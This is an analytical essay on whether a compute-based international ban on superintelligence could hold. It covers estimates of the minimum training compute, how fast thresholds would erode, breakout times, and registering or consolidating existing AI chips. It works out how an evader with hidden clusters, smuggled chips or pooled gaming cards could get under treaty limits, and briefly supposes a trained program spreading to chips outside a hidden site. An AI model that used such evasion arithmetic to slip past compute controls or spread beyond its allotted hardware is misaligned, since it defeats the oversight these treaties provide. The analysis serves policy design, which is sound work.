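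The runs of 2026 have not refuted that view, as all of them used at least several hundred times less compute than frontier runs. But Heim and Pilz were thinking of a world in which each new generation of models needs more chips than the last, which makes developers easier to find. Under a ban, the important number would be the compute needed to reach a given capability, and it would fall. If a capability took 5×10^26 FLOP to reach today and that amount fell 6× a year, it would drop to the compute used to train Covenant-72B in a little under four years. At 3× a year, it would take a little over six.

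## The least compute a superintelligence might need

A falling compute requirement defeats a ban only if it can fall low enough for a small cluster to meet it. If building superintelligence always took at least 10^27 FLOP, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years, and inspectors could permanently ignore clusters that small. If 10^22 FLOP could be enough, the same chips would finish in about a week.

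Nobody knows the least compute a superintelligence might need. Most estimates start from the human brain, because it shows that a physical system of modest size can learn to do science and run companies. A program that learned as efficiently as a brain would need about as much computation as a brain does while growing up.

### Thirty years of one brain

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the FLOP/s that would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. The method he trusts most counts signals. Neurons send each other electrical spikes across junctions known as synapses. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each one passes on between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second on average. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse:

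(10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's compute by scaling up from parts of the visual system that computers can already imitate, though he gives those results less weight. He based an upper limit on the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Landauer's principle it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%.

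These figures cover only running a brain-like program. To estimate training compute, multiply by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

One estimate puts an H100 at about the speed of a human brain. At that speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI's proposed treaty would leave unmonitored could do a brain's first 30 years of computation in about two years. That amount of computation is about equal to the treaty's limit on training.

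| Speed of a brain | Where the figure comes from | Computation in 30 years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 FLOP | 1 week |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | his central estimate | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | high end of his range | 10^26 FLOP | 200 years |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | his unlikely extreme | 10^30 FLOP | 2 million years |

The argument therefore depends on an estimate that spans four orders of magnitude, even without the extreme case. Carlsmith, who is not a neuroscientist, says that little of his evidence is conclusive and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

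Even a precise figure for the brain's computation would show only how much is enough, and a better design might need much less. Carlsmith likewise says his FLOP/s estimates are not direct guides to the minimum. So from a lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, we can conclude at most that the minimum for human-level AI is probably no higher than that, and only if the calculation leaves out nothing important.

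### What a lifetime leaves out

Evolution shaped the wiring of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10^9 seconds don't include any of that. If evolution did most of the learning, developers would have to repeat much of its work. For example, if they had to train a thousand candidate designs for a full lifetime each before finding a good one, the search would take 10^27 FLOP.

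Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks evolution contributed much less. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. He thinks most human intelligence comes from the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units that start out random and learn. Humans have also had little time to evolve since splitting from chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some settings, but he thinks a small team could find them by trial and error.

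Whoever is right, a search for the right design has to succeed only once. If somebody published a good design, everyone after them would need only a single lifetime's worth of compute. The search could also take place on many small clusters, or before a ban began.

Learning could also take far more compute if AI needs much more of it, relative to a year of work, than people do. Training a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's brain does in a year of work. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI, which Byrnes thinks someone extrapolated from language models. If the AI runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and the ratio is 300 million, training would take about 10^31 FLOP, or 20,000 times as much as Grok 4's training used.

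Byrnes thinks the gap exists mainly because different learning algorithms have different ratios. If so, the ratio for language models is weak evidence about the ratio for a brain-like program. Other people think the gap exists because humans die too soon. They argue that a network as large as the brain would keep gaining from millions of years of experience, but no animal lives that long. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap.

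Translating neurons into FLOP is also uncertain, and Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's numbers are too high. He prefers 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, and calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. His main reason is that simulating a machine takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers thousands of times faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer struggled to get a nearly perfect software copy of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz, to run on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact copies ran well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. If developers understood how the brain learns, they could program that method directly, without simulating neurons.

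Memory could be a bigger obstacle than speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds information that a program needs, the program might take up 10 to 100 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 125 to 1,250 H100s, far more than MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores less than 10 gigabytes. He raised this to 100 gigabytes, which two H100s could hold, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. He lists being wrong about memory among his main doubts. Jacob Cannell argued that training would need about 1,000 graphics processors because of the memory required.

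### From a person to a superintelligence

Thirty years of learning produces only a human adult, and the extra compute needed to reach superintelligence depends on how quickly ability rises with compute.

A critic commenting on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimates how much compute a superintelligence would need from the progress of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaZero's play by about 2 to 4 standard deviations of ability among human Go players. By the critic's estimate, going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a program 3 standard deviations better than the best human would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. If matching a skilled human takes 10^24 FLOP, a superintelligence would then take between 3×10^25 and 3×10^26.

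In practice, the critic expects slower gains once AI matches the best humans, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same gap would take about 40,000 times as much compute, or 4×10^28 FLOP. Go is also a narrow game with fixed rules, and nobody knows whether scientific ability would improve in the same way.

Some people who expect AI systems to take over AI research reach a similar number by different reasoning. One guess from online debates about AI takeoff is that training a superintelligence would take about 10^29 FLOP after the equivalent of decades of algorithmic progress, which fast AI systems doing the research might make in a year. That is about 200 times Grok 4's training compute and 100 times the highest limit in any of the published treaty proposals. Failed attempts could raise the total. Training 10,000 unsuccessful designs at GPT-4's scale,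 about 2×10^25 FLOP each, would take 2×10^29 FLOP.

The guess is that 10^29 FLOP would be enough for the first success after decades of progress, not that it would be necessary. If it were necessary, a ban would have a wide safety margin, but a smaller run might also work. Researchers could also keep improving the algorithms after the first success. At 6× a year, they would reduce the compute needed from 10^29 to 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 100,000, in less than seven years.

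A program with human ability might also become superhuman without further training. Byrnes points out that developers could run it faster than a brain, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. The hardware limits the speed and number of copies. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, 16 H100s would run 16 copies at human speed, about the size of a small research team. If it takes 10^13, they would run 1,600. If the program spread to chips outside the hidden site, the cluster threshold would no longer limit the number of copies.

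### Programs that need less than a brain

Evolution selected for survival and had almost no chance to select for skill at physics or programming, so a program built for intellectual work could be more efficient than the human brain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has noted that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. He thinks the human brain is better suited to science than to chess, though it's unclear by how much. He finds it conceivable that an AI with the intelligence of a crow, designed specifically for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both.

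MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually produced human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, although that might take a hundred or a thousand years. He thinks a superintelligence could build human-level AI on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed to do what people do, and it is too slow to process video in real time.

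There is some rough evidence that present-day AI already uses computation efficiently once trained. Byrnes compares GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with the tenth of the cortex that he thinks does similar work. If a thought takes about 0.3 seconds, that part of the cortex uses about 3×10^12 FLOP per thought, whereas GPT-3 uses about 3×10^11 FLOP to process a word and learn from it. GPT-3 would be ten times as efficient if the two steps were comparable, but Byrnes calls the analogy between them vague.

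On Carlsmith's central estimate, Grok 4's training used as much computation as 500 people's brains do in their first 30 years, and it did not produce a superintelligence. Grok 4 has also read far more than 500 people could, so some of the extra computation gave it knowledge that no person has. Still, if the brain estimate is even roughly right, a much more efficient way to learn is possible.

### A different kind of learning algorithm

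Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks this approach will never lead to superintelligence, however much compute developers add. He expects a different basic method of building AI to replace it in perhaps 5 to 25 years. The new method would copy the brain's way of learning, which he compares to AlphaZero's because it builds up its abilities from nothing.

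Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could then train a human-level AI from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would be 2×10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on 16 H100s. A single RTX 5090 gaming card would need one and a half to three years, depending on the number format. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a developer would need approval for such a run because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but inspectors would have no reason to visit the building. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups around the world to have the necessary hardware.

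His estimate of the compute needed to run a human-level AI is more careful than his headline suggests. In 2023 he gave 75% odds that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough three years after the method became widely known. He wrote that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with extra computation.

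Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research and at most two years. He reasons that if a system can reach human understanding without copying it from text, there is no obvious reason why it would stop there. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he also argues that a brain-like AI, unlike a language model, would not owe its ability to training data, and that researchers could test changes to it quickly on small machines. If so, the yearly rates measured for language models could not be used to predict how fast a brain-like AI's compute requirement would fall.

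The critic disagrees with nearly every step. The core of today's language models is also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, but turning it into useful systems took years, and the brain looks more complicated. A new method would be weak and inefficient at first, and developers would probably combine it with language models and use huge clusters to get results early. The critic imagines a first version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, or 10^27 FLOP on the central estimate. In that scenario, someone would have used a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

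This objection seems stronger to me without a ban on large runs than with one. A ban would stop developers from building that wasteful first version, which might delay the new method for a long time. But governments would also lose the warning that a large run would give them. If researchers confined to small machines made the method efficient anyway, the first impressive result could come from a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

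### Why governments might not notice

Sudden jumps give governments less time to react than steady progress does. The largest jump could come from a new paradigm, which could cut the compute requirement a thousandfold or more before anyone had revised a threshold.

Scher and colleagues would track progress by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's list of approved techniques would also apply only in that range. Both measures rely on a dangerous method showing its promise in runs of that size, as today's methods do. Developers could try out a brain-like method in runs far below 10^22 FLOP without needing approval or submitting a model for testing.

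The treaty's definition of AI is deliberately broad, because covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to race ahead with methods outside its wording. The broad definition would make a new method illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. MIRI's plan for policing research relies on only a small number of people having the skills to build today's AI. A new paradigm might come from neuroscientists or hobbyists whom no agency was watching.

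Scher and colleagues concede most of this, including that their agreement "would not be robust" to the success of another paradigm. They cite reasoning models as an early sign that the field may already be moving away from the methods their thresholds assume. The agreement could extend its research restrictions to any paradigm that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But someone would have to recognise that paradigm in time, and Byrnes expects the right one to look like an obscure academic niche until two years or less before superintelligence arrives.

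## How many years a limit could last: worked estimates

Better algorithms and better chips erode a compute limit together. Both have improved by a roughly constant factor each year, so a short formula can turn them into a date:

years = log10(requirement today ÷ FLOP the actor can perform in a year) ÷ (log10 of software gain + log10 of hardware gain)

The top line is the actor's shortfall today and the bottom line is a year's progress, both in factors of ten. Software gain is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, and hardware gain is the factor by which the actor's own chips speed up each year. The result is the number of years until a one-year training run would be enough.

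### One gaming card and sixteen AI chips

Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence today would take 10^28 FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and it lies between the low estimates based on the brain and the highest guesses of people who expect a fast takeoff.

A gaming card like the RTX 5090 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, or 3×10^21 FLOP a year, so the run would take it about 3 million years. To finish in one year, it would need to close a gap of 6.5 factors of ten. If the compute required falls 3× a year and hardware improves 1.37× a year, the gap shrinks by 0.48 + 0.14 ≈ 0.61 factors of ten a year and closes in 6.5 ÷ 0.61, or about 11 years. Sixteen H100s perform about 5×10^23 FLOP a year, so their gap is 4.3 factors of ten and closes in about 7 years.

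| Pace of progress | Software gain per year | Hardware gain per year | One gaming card | 16 of the newest AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 3× | 1.37× | 11 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| Catch-up | 20× | 1.37× | 4.5 years | 3 years | 3.3 years |
| Slowed by a ban | 1.5× | 1.06× | 32 years | 21 years | 24 years |
| Research stopped | none | 1.06× | over 250 years | about 170 years | never |

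The last two columns differ because MIRI's draft treaty defines its cluster threshold by speed. Sixteen chips bought ten years from now would be faster than 16 H100s and so would break the rule, but they would fit in the same room. An evader who stayed within the legal speed would gain only from better software.

The historical software rate is the old estimate for pre-training, and the hardware rate lies between Epoch AI's long-run and recent figures. The 20× rate is Scher's forecast for catch-up progress, so that row applies mainly if someone trained a dangerous model before the ban. At 6× a year, the middle value for capabilities that nobody has reached yet, the card would need about 7 years and the 16 newest chips about 5. The rates for a slowed pace are Rahman's guesses about progress under MIRI's treaty.

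An evader would usually do better to wait than to start right away. At the historical pace, each year of delay cuts the time a run takes to about a quarter. Someone facing a four-year run could wait a year, buy newer chips, and finish two years from now.

### Which assumptions matter

Nobody knows the compute requirement to within a factor of a hundred, but making it a hundred times larger or smaller moves the card's date by only about 3 years at the historical pace of progress. The pace matters far more. Raising the requirement a millionfold at the historical pace would add 10 years, while slowing progress to the pace Rahman assumes would add more than 20.

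| What changes | Historical | Catch-up | Slowed by a ban | Research stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement is 100 times larger | 3.3 years later | 1.4 later | 10 later | 79 later |
| One invention as large as the transformer (7.2×) | 1.4 years earlier | 0.6 earlier | 4.3 earlier | 34 earlier |
| A new method that needs a thousandth of the compute | 4.9 years earlier | 2.1 earlier | 15 earlier | 119 earlier |
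| 1,000 gaming cards train together | 3.9 years earlier | 1.7 earlier | 12 earlier | 95 earlier |

The table also shows that the more a ban slows ordinary progress, the more years a single invention or a pooled network takes away. At the slowed pace, a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would cut the card's 32 years to 17.

The bottom row includes the compute lost when training is spread over many sites. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that loss to a factor of nearly 4 for 1,000 sites. At the RTX 5090's launch price, those cards would cost about $2 million.

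A limit would last longer if the requirement could never fall below 10^24 FLOP. A gaming card would take over 300 years to perform that many operations today, and once the requirement reached this floor, only faster hardware could shorten that time. The time until a gaming card is enough would rise from 11 years to 18 at the historical pace, and from 32 years to about 99 at the slowed pace. The floor would add much less time for sixteen H100s, since they can perform 10^24 FLOP in two years.

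Scarce training data would also delay a small group, particularly one that could not copy a stronger model. Developers might bring the date forward by moving more of the work from training to running the model. But a gaming card might be able to train a system over a year and still be too small or too slow to run it usefully, which would push the date back.

### Steady progress needs growing effort

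The formula treats each rate as constant, which is probably its most pessimistic assumption about a long ban. If algorithms became 1.5× as efficient each year for 32 years, they would end up more than 400,000 times as efficient. Researchers working in secret with few chips might not sustain that rate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

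yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as A rises, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. In the past E grew quickly, so A could grow by a steady percentage. If a ban froze E, A would grow in proportion to time^(1/β), so its percentage growth would shrink each year.

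Tadepalli's figures allow the same calculation for a frozen research staff. If research effort stayed at its level on the day the ban began and hardware improved 6% a year, the gaming card would need about 95 years and the 16 newest AI chips about 40. With a tenth of that effort, the card would need about 160 years. These estimates assume that a single curve, fitted to about a decade of rapid growth, holds for a century, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates.

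AI systems that do research could cancel this effect. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, argues that getting from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability would take less time than getting from 60% to 80%, because existing models already help to build their successors. If so, a ban that began at a higher level of capability would start with faster software progress as well as a shorter distance to the dangerous capability.

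### When the legal threshold fails

A training threshold can become too high to prevent superintelligence long before a home computer could train it. If training superintelligence initially takes 10^28 FLOP, the requirement would fall to MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 8 years at a 3× reduction a year, 3 years at 20× and 23 years at 1.5×. After that, the limit would no longer automatically ban a run that could produce superintelligence. In declared data centres, stopping such a run would depend on inspectors recognising the danger when they reviewed the plans.

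A hidden cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would be able to do the work in a year soon after the requirement fell below 10^24. The delay would be about eight months at the historical pace and about three months at the catch-up pace.

A single gaming card would become sufficient slightly before the requirement fell to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's treaty requires no approval. In all three cases with software progress, the rule would therefore fail because people could do a dangerous run at home before the treaty permitted one.

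### How fast the limits would have to fall

At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, governments would have to lower both thresholds by a factor of three each year to keep up. If the requirement were 10^28, they would not have to start immediately, since 10^24 is 10,000 times lower.

To keep the training threshold at least a hundred times below the requirement, they could leave it alone until the requirement fell to 10^26 and then lower it in proportion. The cluster threshold would have to fall with it.

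| Pace of progress | Lowering has to begin | After that, limits halve every | Cluster limit covers one new gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | after 4 years | 7.6 months | after 6 years |
| Catch-up | after 1.5 years | 2.8 months | after 2.5 years |
| Slowed by a ban | after 11 years | 20 months | after 18 years |

The last column uses MIRI's rating of an RTX 5090 as 0.42 of an H100 and assumes that cards get faster each year. To keep the margin, governments would have to start regulating individual gaming cards 5 years before one could train a superintelligence if software progress continued at the historical pace, and 14 years before at the slowed pace. Without any software progress, the limits could stay where they were, but if gaming cards improved 6% a year, a single card would still exceed the 16-chip limit after about 60 years.

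A yearly review, as in Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty, would be too slow at the catch-up pace. The compute required would fall twentyfold between meetings, so the parties would have to set each threshold a year ahead by guessing what researchers would discover.

*AI breakout time* proposes setting the limit by working back from the delay that governments need. Breakout time is how long someone who broke the ban would need to reach a dangerous capability. The old nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. For AI, the essay recommends two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that a nominal three years might turn out to be one, and governments need about a year to react. If somebody leaked a more efficient algorithm, the authority would allow fewer chips or order companies to delete their strongest models.

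Solving the formula for cluster size gives the largest hidden cluster that would leave three years. With a requirement of 10^28 FLOP and fixed chips, that is about 12,000 H100s if software improves 3× a year, 94,000 at 1.5×, and 40 at 20×. To still leave three years after one year has passed, the limit would have to drop to about 4,000 at 3× and 2 at 20×. This wide range makes it hard to choose one limit in advance. The essay also counts AI that fully automates AI research as dangerous, which is easier to reach than superintelligence. It puts that point within one or two years at current rates, and therefore proposes deleting the weights of the newest models at the outset.

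### What others have estimated

Few people have published a number for how long a limit could hold, and those who have are often describing different events.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses the same kind of arithmetic with software alone. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. The other main estimates concern Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, introduces in *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the United States and China track nearly all AI chips and slowly raise a shared ceiling on capabilities, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) discusses how long such a deal could last.

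| Source | Situation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States pauses alone | about 6 months until a Chinese company catches up |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China pause, without global enforcement | probably a couple of years until the next country catches up |
| Carlsmith | An evader with 10% of the leader's compute catches up with a paused leader | a little over 2 years |
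| Carlsmith | The same, with 1% | about 4.5 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | A secret project with 1.5% of chips gains a decisive advantage | more than a decade |
| A contributor to Plan A, commenting on *AI 2040* | Heavy limits on compute while research continues | 15 to 30 years in many scenarios |

Carlsmith's figures measure the time to match a leader who has stopped, so reaching superintelligence would take longer. If the leader stopped at the level of Grok 4 and superintelligence took 10^28 FLOP, an evader with 1% of the compute would need about 7 years to reach it at his rate. He suspects that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining a limit for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer. He doubts that a pause could last for decades, mainly because one state cannot easily check whether another is secretly improving its algorithms. He also thinks the first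 few years would be the most valuable for safety research, so a limit that eventually failed could still be worthwhile.

The Plan A estimate for a secret project is harder to reconcile with the formula. Koopmanschap and Barten give a count of about 1.12 million AI chips attributed to China. If China hid 1.5% of them, and each was as fast as an H100, the hidden chips could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's every year. If the requirement is 10^28 FLOP, software progress of 3× a year would make a run that size enough in under 3 years. For the limit to last a decade, the deal would have to hold software progress below about 1.34× a year, or the requirement would have to be around 3×10^31 FLOP. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic research, so slower software progress could explain the estimate, but the deal would have to restrict research more successfully than Rahman expects under MIRI's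 stricter treaty.

Astral Codex Ten sets a second deadline. Once a university's hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between states that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could hide the few machines needed. The essay puts that point within a few decades and concludes that governments should achieve what they want from the deal before then. Plan A's designers accept this. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so".

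The contributor who guessed 15 to 30 years works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, and prefers tight limits on compute to direct limits on research. If the limit lasts until one gaming card is enough, and hardware improves only 6% a year, that guess implies software progress of 1.6× to 2.6× a year. Those rates are between Rahman's and the historical rate, so the guess fits the formula if a shortage of compute alone slows research noticeably, but the evidence on whether it would is contradictory.

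*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It*, aims to prevent superintelligence for decades, longer than any of these estimates. Measured against a gaming card, and with the same slow hardware progress, a ban would last 30 years if software improved no faster than 1.55× a year, 50 years if no faster than 1.27×, and a century if no faster than 1.10×. Cutting research effort to a tenth would bring software progress into that range within a few years, if AI did not replace the missing researchers. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that laws and social disapproval could slow progress dramatically, but warns that more people could learn to improve frontier algorithms as knowledge spreads, and that the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

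## Registering, consolidating or destroying the chips that already exist

The estimates so far mostly describe an evader who starts with a few hidden chips. But when a ban begins, companies will already own millions of AI chips, and some of their data centres could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about a week. What governments do with this installed stock largely determines how quickly a state that abandons the ban could build superintelligence.

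### How many chips there are and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unidentified owners. Only about 15% of the chips are in buildings that Epoch AI has found, partly because it looked only for large sites.

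Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But the owners are often not the users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so inspectors could not tell from a list of owners who was training what. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

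The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a higher total of about 22 million.

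Computing capacity grew 2.6× in the latest year Epoch AI measured. At that rate, 22 million H100-equivalents would have become about 45 million by the autumn of 2026. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

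These totals leave out chips that sellers still hold in stock and chips from smaller makers. Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker delivers it, sometimes to a company that assembles servers, so a counted chip may not reach a data centre until weeks or months later. A government taking an inventory on the first day of a ban would need to search warehouses and assembly plants as well as data centres.

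### How fast chips wear out

Scher and colleagues say that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, probably in part because owners replace working chips with faster ones. If a ban stopped production, owners would keep their old chips running for as long as they could.

The existing chips are also fairly new. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's computing power even if no chip ever failed. With sales growing 2.5× a year, those shipments would account for 84% of it.

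Chip failures would do little to reduce the available computing power in the first few years of a ban. If every chip failed exactly five years after its sale and production stopped the day the ban began, about 85% of the computing power would still work after three years, 61% after four, and none after five. Real chips would fail more gradually, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow factories to replace them. Failures might help a production freeze that lasted a decade, although someone hiding a small cluster could keep spare chips for repairs.

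### Why tracking new chips is not enough

Some plans for controlling AI do not include finding the chips that already exist. One argument for leaving them alone is that new chips will soon outnumber them. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year, today's chips would make up 16% of the world's computing power in two years and 1% in five.

Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 220,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds the drafters assume, those chips could perform 10^28 FLOP, the illustrative requirement used above, in about 17 months, however many monitored chips were built in the meantime. A ban would also limit production, so the share of old chips would fall much more slowly than in this example.

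Voluntary registration would not account for every chip either, because some owners would refuse. The two main parties, the United States and China, would also distrust each other's totals, since each would assume the other was hiding chips.

### Breakout time

For a state that already has the chips, a rough minimum breakout time, counted up to superintelligence, is:

breakout time = time to get the chips back into use + training compute ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

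The table gives the second part, assuming each H100-equivalent delivers 10^15 FLOP/s after losses. The national figures are Epoch AI's location shares multiplied by a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run of 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in the United States | 15.8 million | 9 hours | 1 week |
| All chips in China | 2.2 million | 2.6 days | 53 days |
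| One very large data centre | 700,000 | 8 days | 5 months |
| Chips smuggled into China, median estimate | 660,000 | 9 days | 6 months |
| 1% of the world's stock | 220,000 | 26 days | 17 months |

The data centre in the third row is the size of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. The table greatly underestimates the times for whole countries, because nobody has trained a model on chips spread over that many sites and because developers would need experiments and probably several attempts, but it still gives an idea of the scale of the problem. If governments need about a year to react, as the essay *AI breakout time* argues, a country could keep only about 320,000 H100-equivalents within easy reach, less than half of New Carlisle's capacity, even if algorithms stopped improving.

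Governments can treat existing chips more or less strictly. The last column of the next table assumes a state that holds a tenth of the stock, roughly China's share, and a requirement of 10^28 FLOP.

| Measure | What inspectors can check | Lost use of AI | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | what owners declare | none | about 50 days, possibly unnoticed |
| Location checks | where a chip is | none | about 50 days, possibly unnoticed |
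| Consolidation | how many chips are at each site | little | about 50 days, with early warning |
| Existing models only | what kind of work the chips do | new large models | about 50 days, plus reconnecting the chips |
| Switching off | that the chips draw no power | everything those chips do | about 50 days, plus restarting them |
| Destruction | that the chips are gone | the same, permanently | a decade or more if the factories go too |

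Every measure short of destroying the chips leaves the computing time needed for a breakout the same. Stricter measures help mainly by revealing a breakout sooner and making it easier for other states to stop it.

### A register and location checks

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of where AI chips are. Under MIRI's draft, each state would have 120 days to submit one, covering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It would list the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers, as well as the links between them. States would update the register every 90 days. Owners would have to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move.

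Broken chips would count as working chips on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a thousand chips as scrap and repair them in secret. The draft also forbids owners from selling parts of scrapped chips without permission.

Governments would check the register against sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server manufacturers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher (2025) expects most owners to report their chips because they are companies that usually obey the law. An early version of the treaty set the limit at eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000, so even that rule would have affected few individuals.

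A register shows where chips were when last inspected, but location checks could show where they are now. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

Current chips have protected areas that might support location checks, but their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, does not include these checks. Scher and colleagues suggest combining the necessary update with security patches that owners want. Owners could still refuse it, and a state could probably defeat the checks. The drafters think location checks would mostly help against private evaders. They cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop.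 Governments would then have to wait for new chips or refit the old ones, which the drafters think might take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

Of the proposals in the same comparison, only MIRI's treaty requires consolidation, which means keeping every cluster above the threshold at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Large data centres would mostly stay where they are, with cameras and other monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would still own their chips but would move them to shared sites and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

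Consolidation makes inspection much cheaper. Inspectors would have to watch 5,000 sites if 500,000 chips were in clusters of 100, but only 50 if they were in clusters of 10,000. Consolidation also gives other states a target, since they could cut the power to one large site much more easily than they could find thousands of small ones. The drafters hope that this would discourage a breakout.

The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an airport with scheduled international flights within 12 hours. It would also let the treaty's technical body order a state to combine its sites if there were too many to monitor.

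Appendix D of the agreement sets a timetable for finding the clusters, starting with the largest:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registering it | Time it would need for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | day 1 | 1.2 days or less |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |
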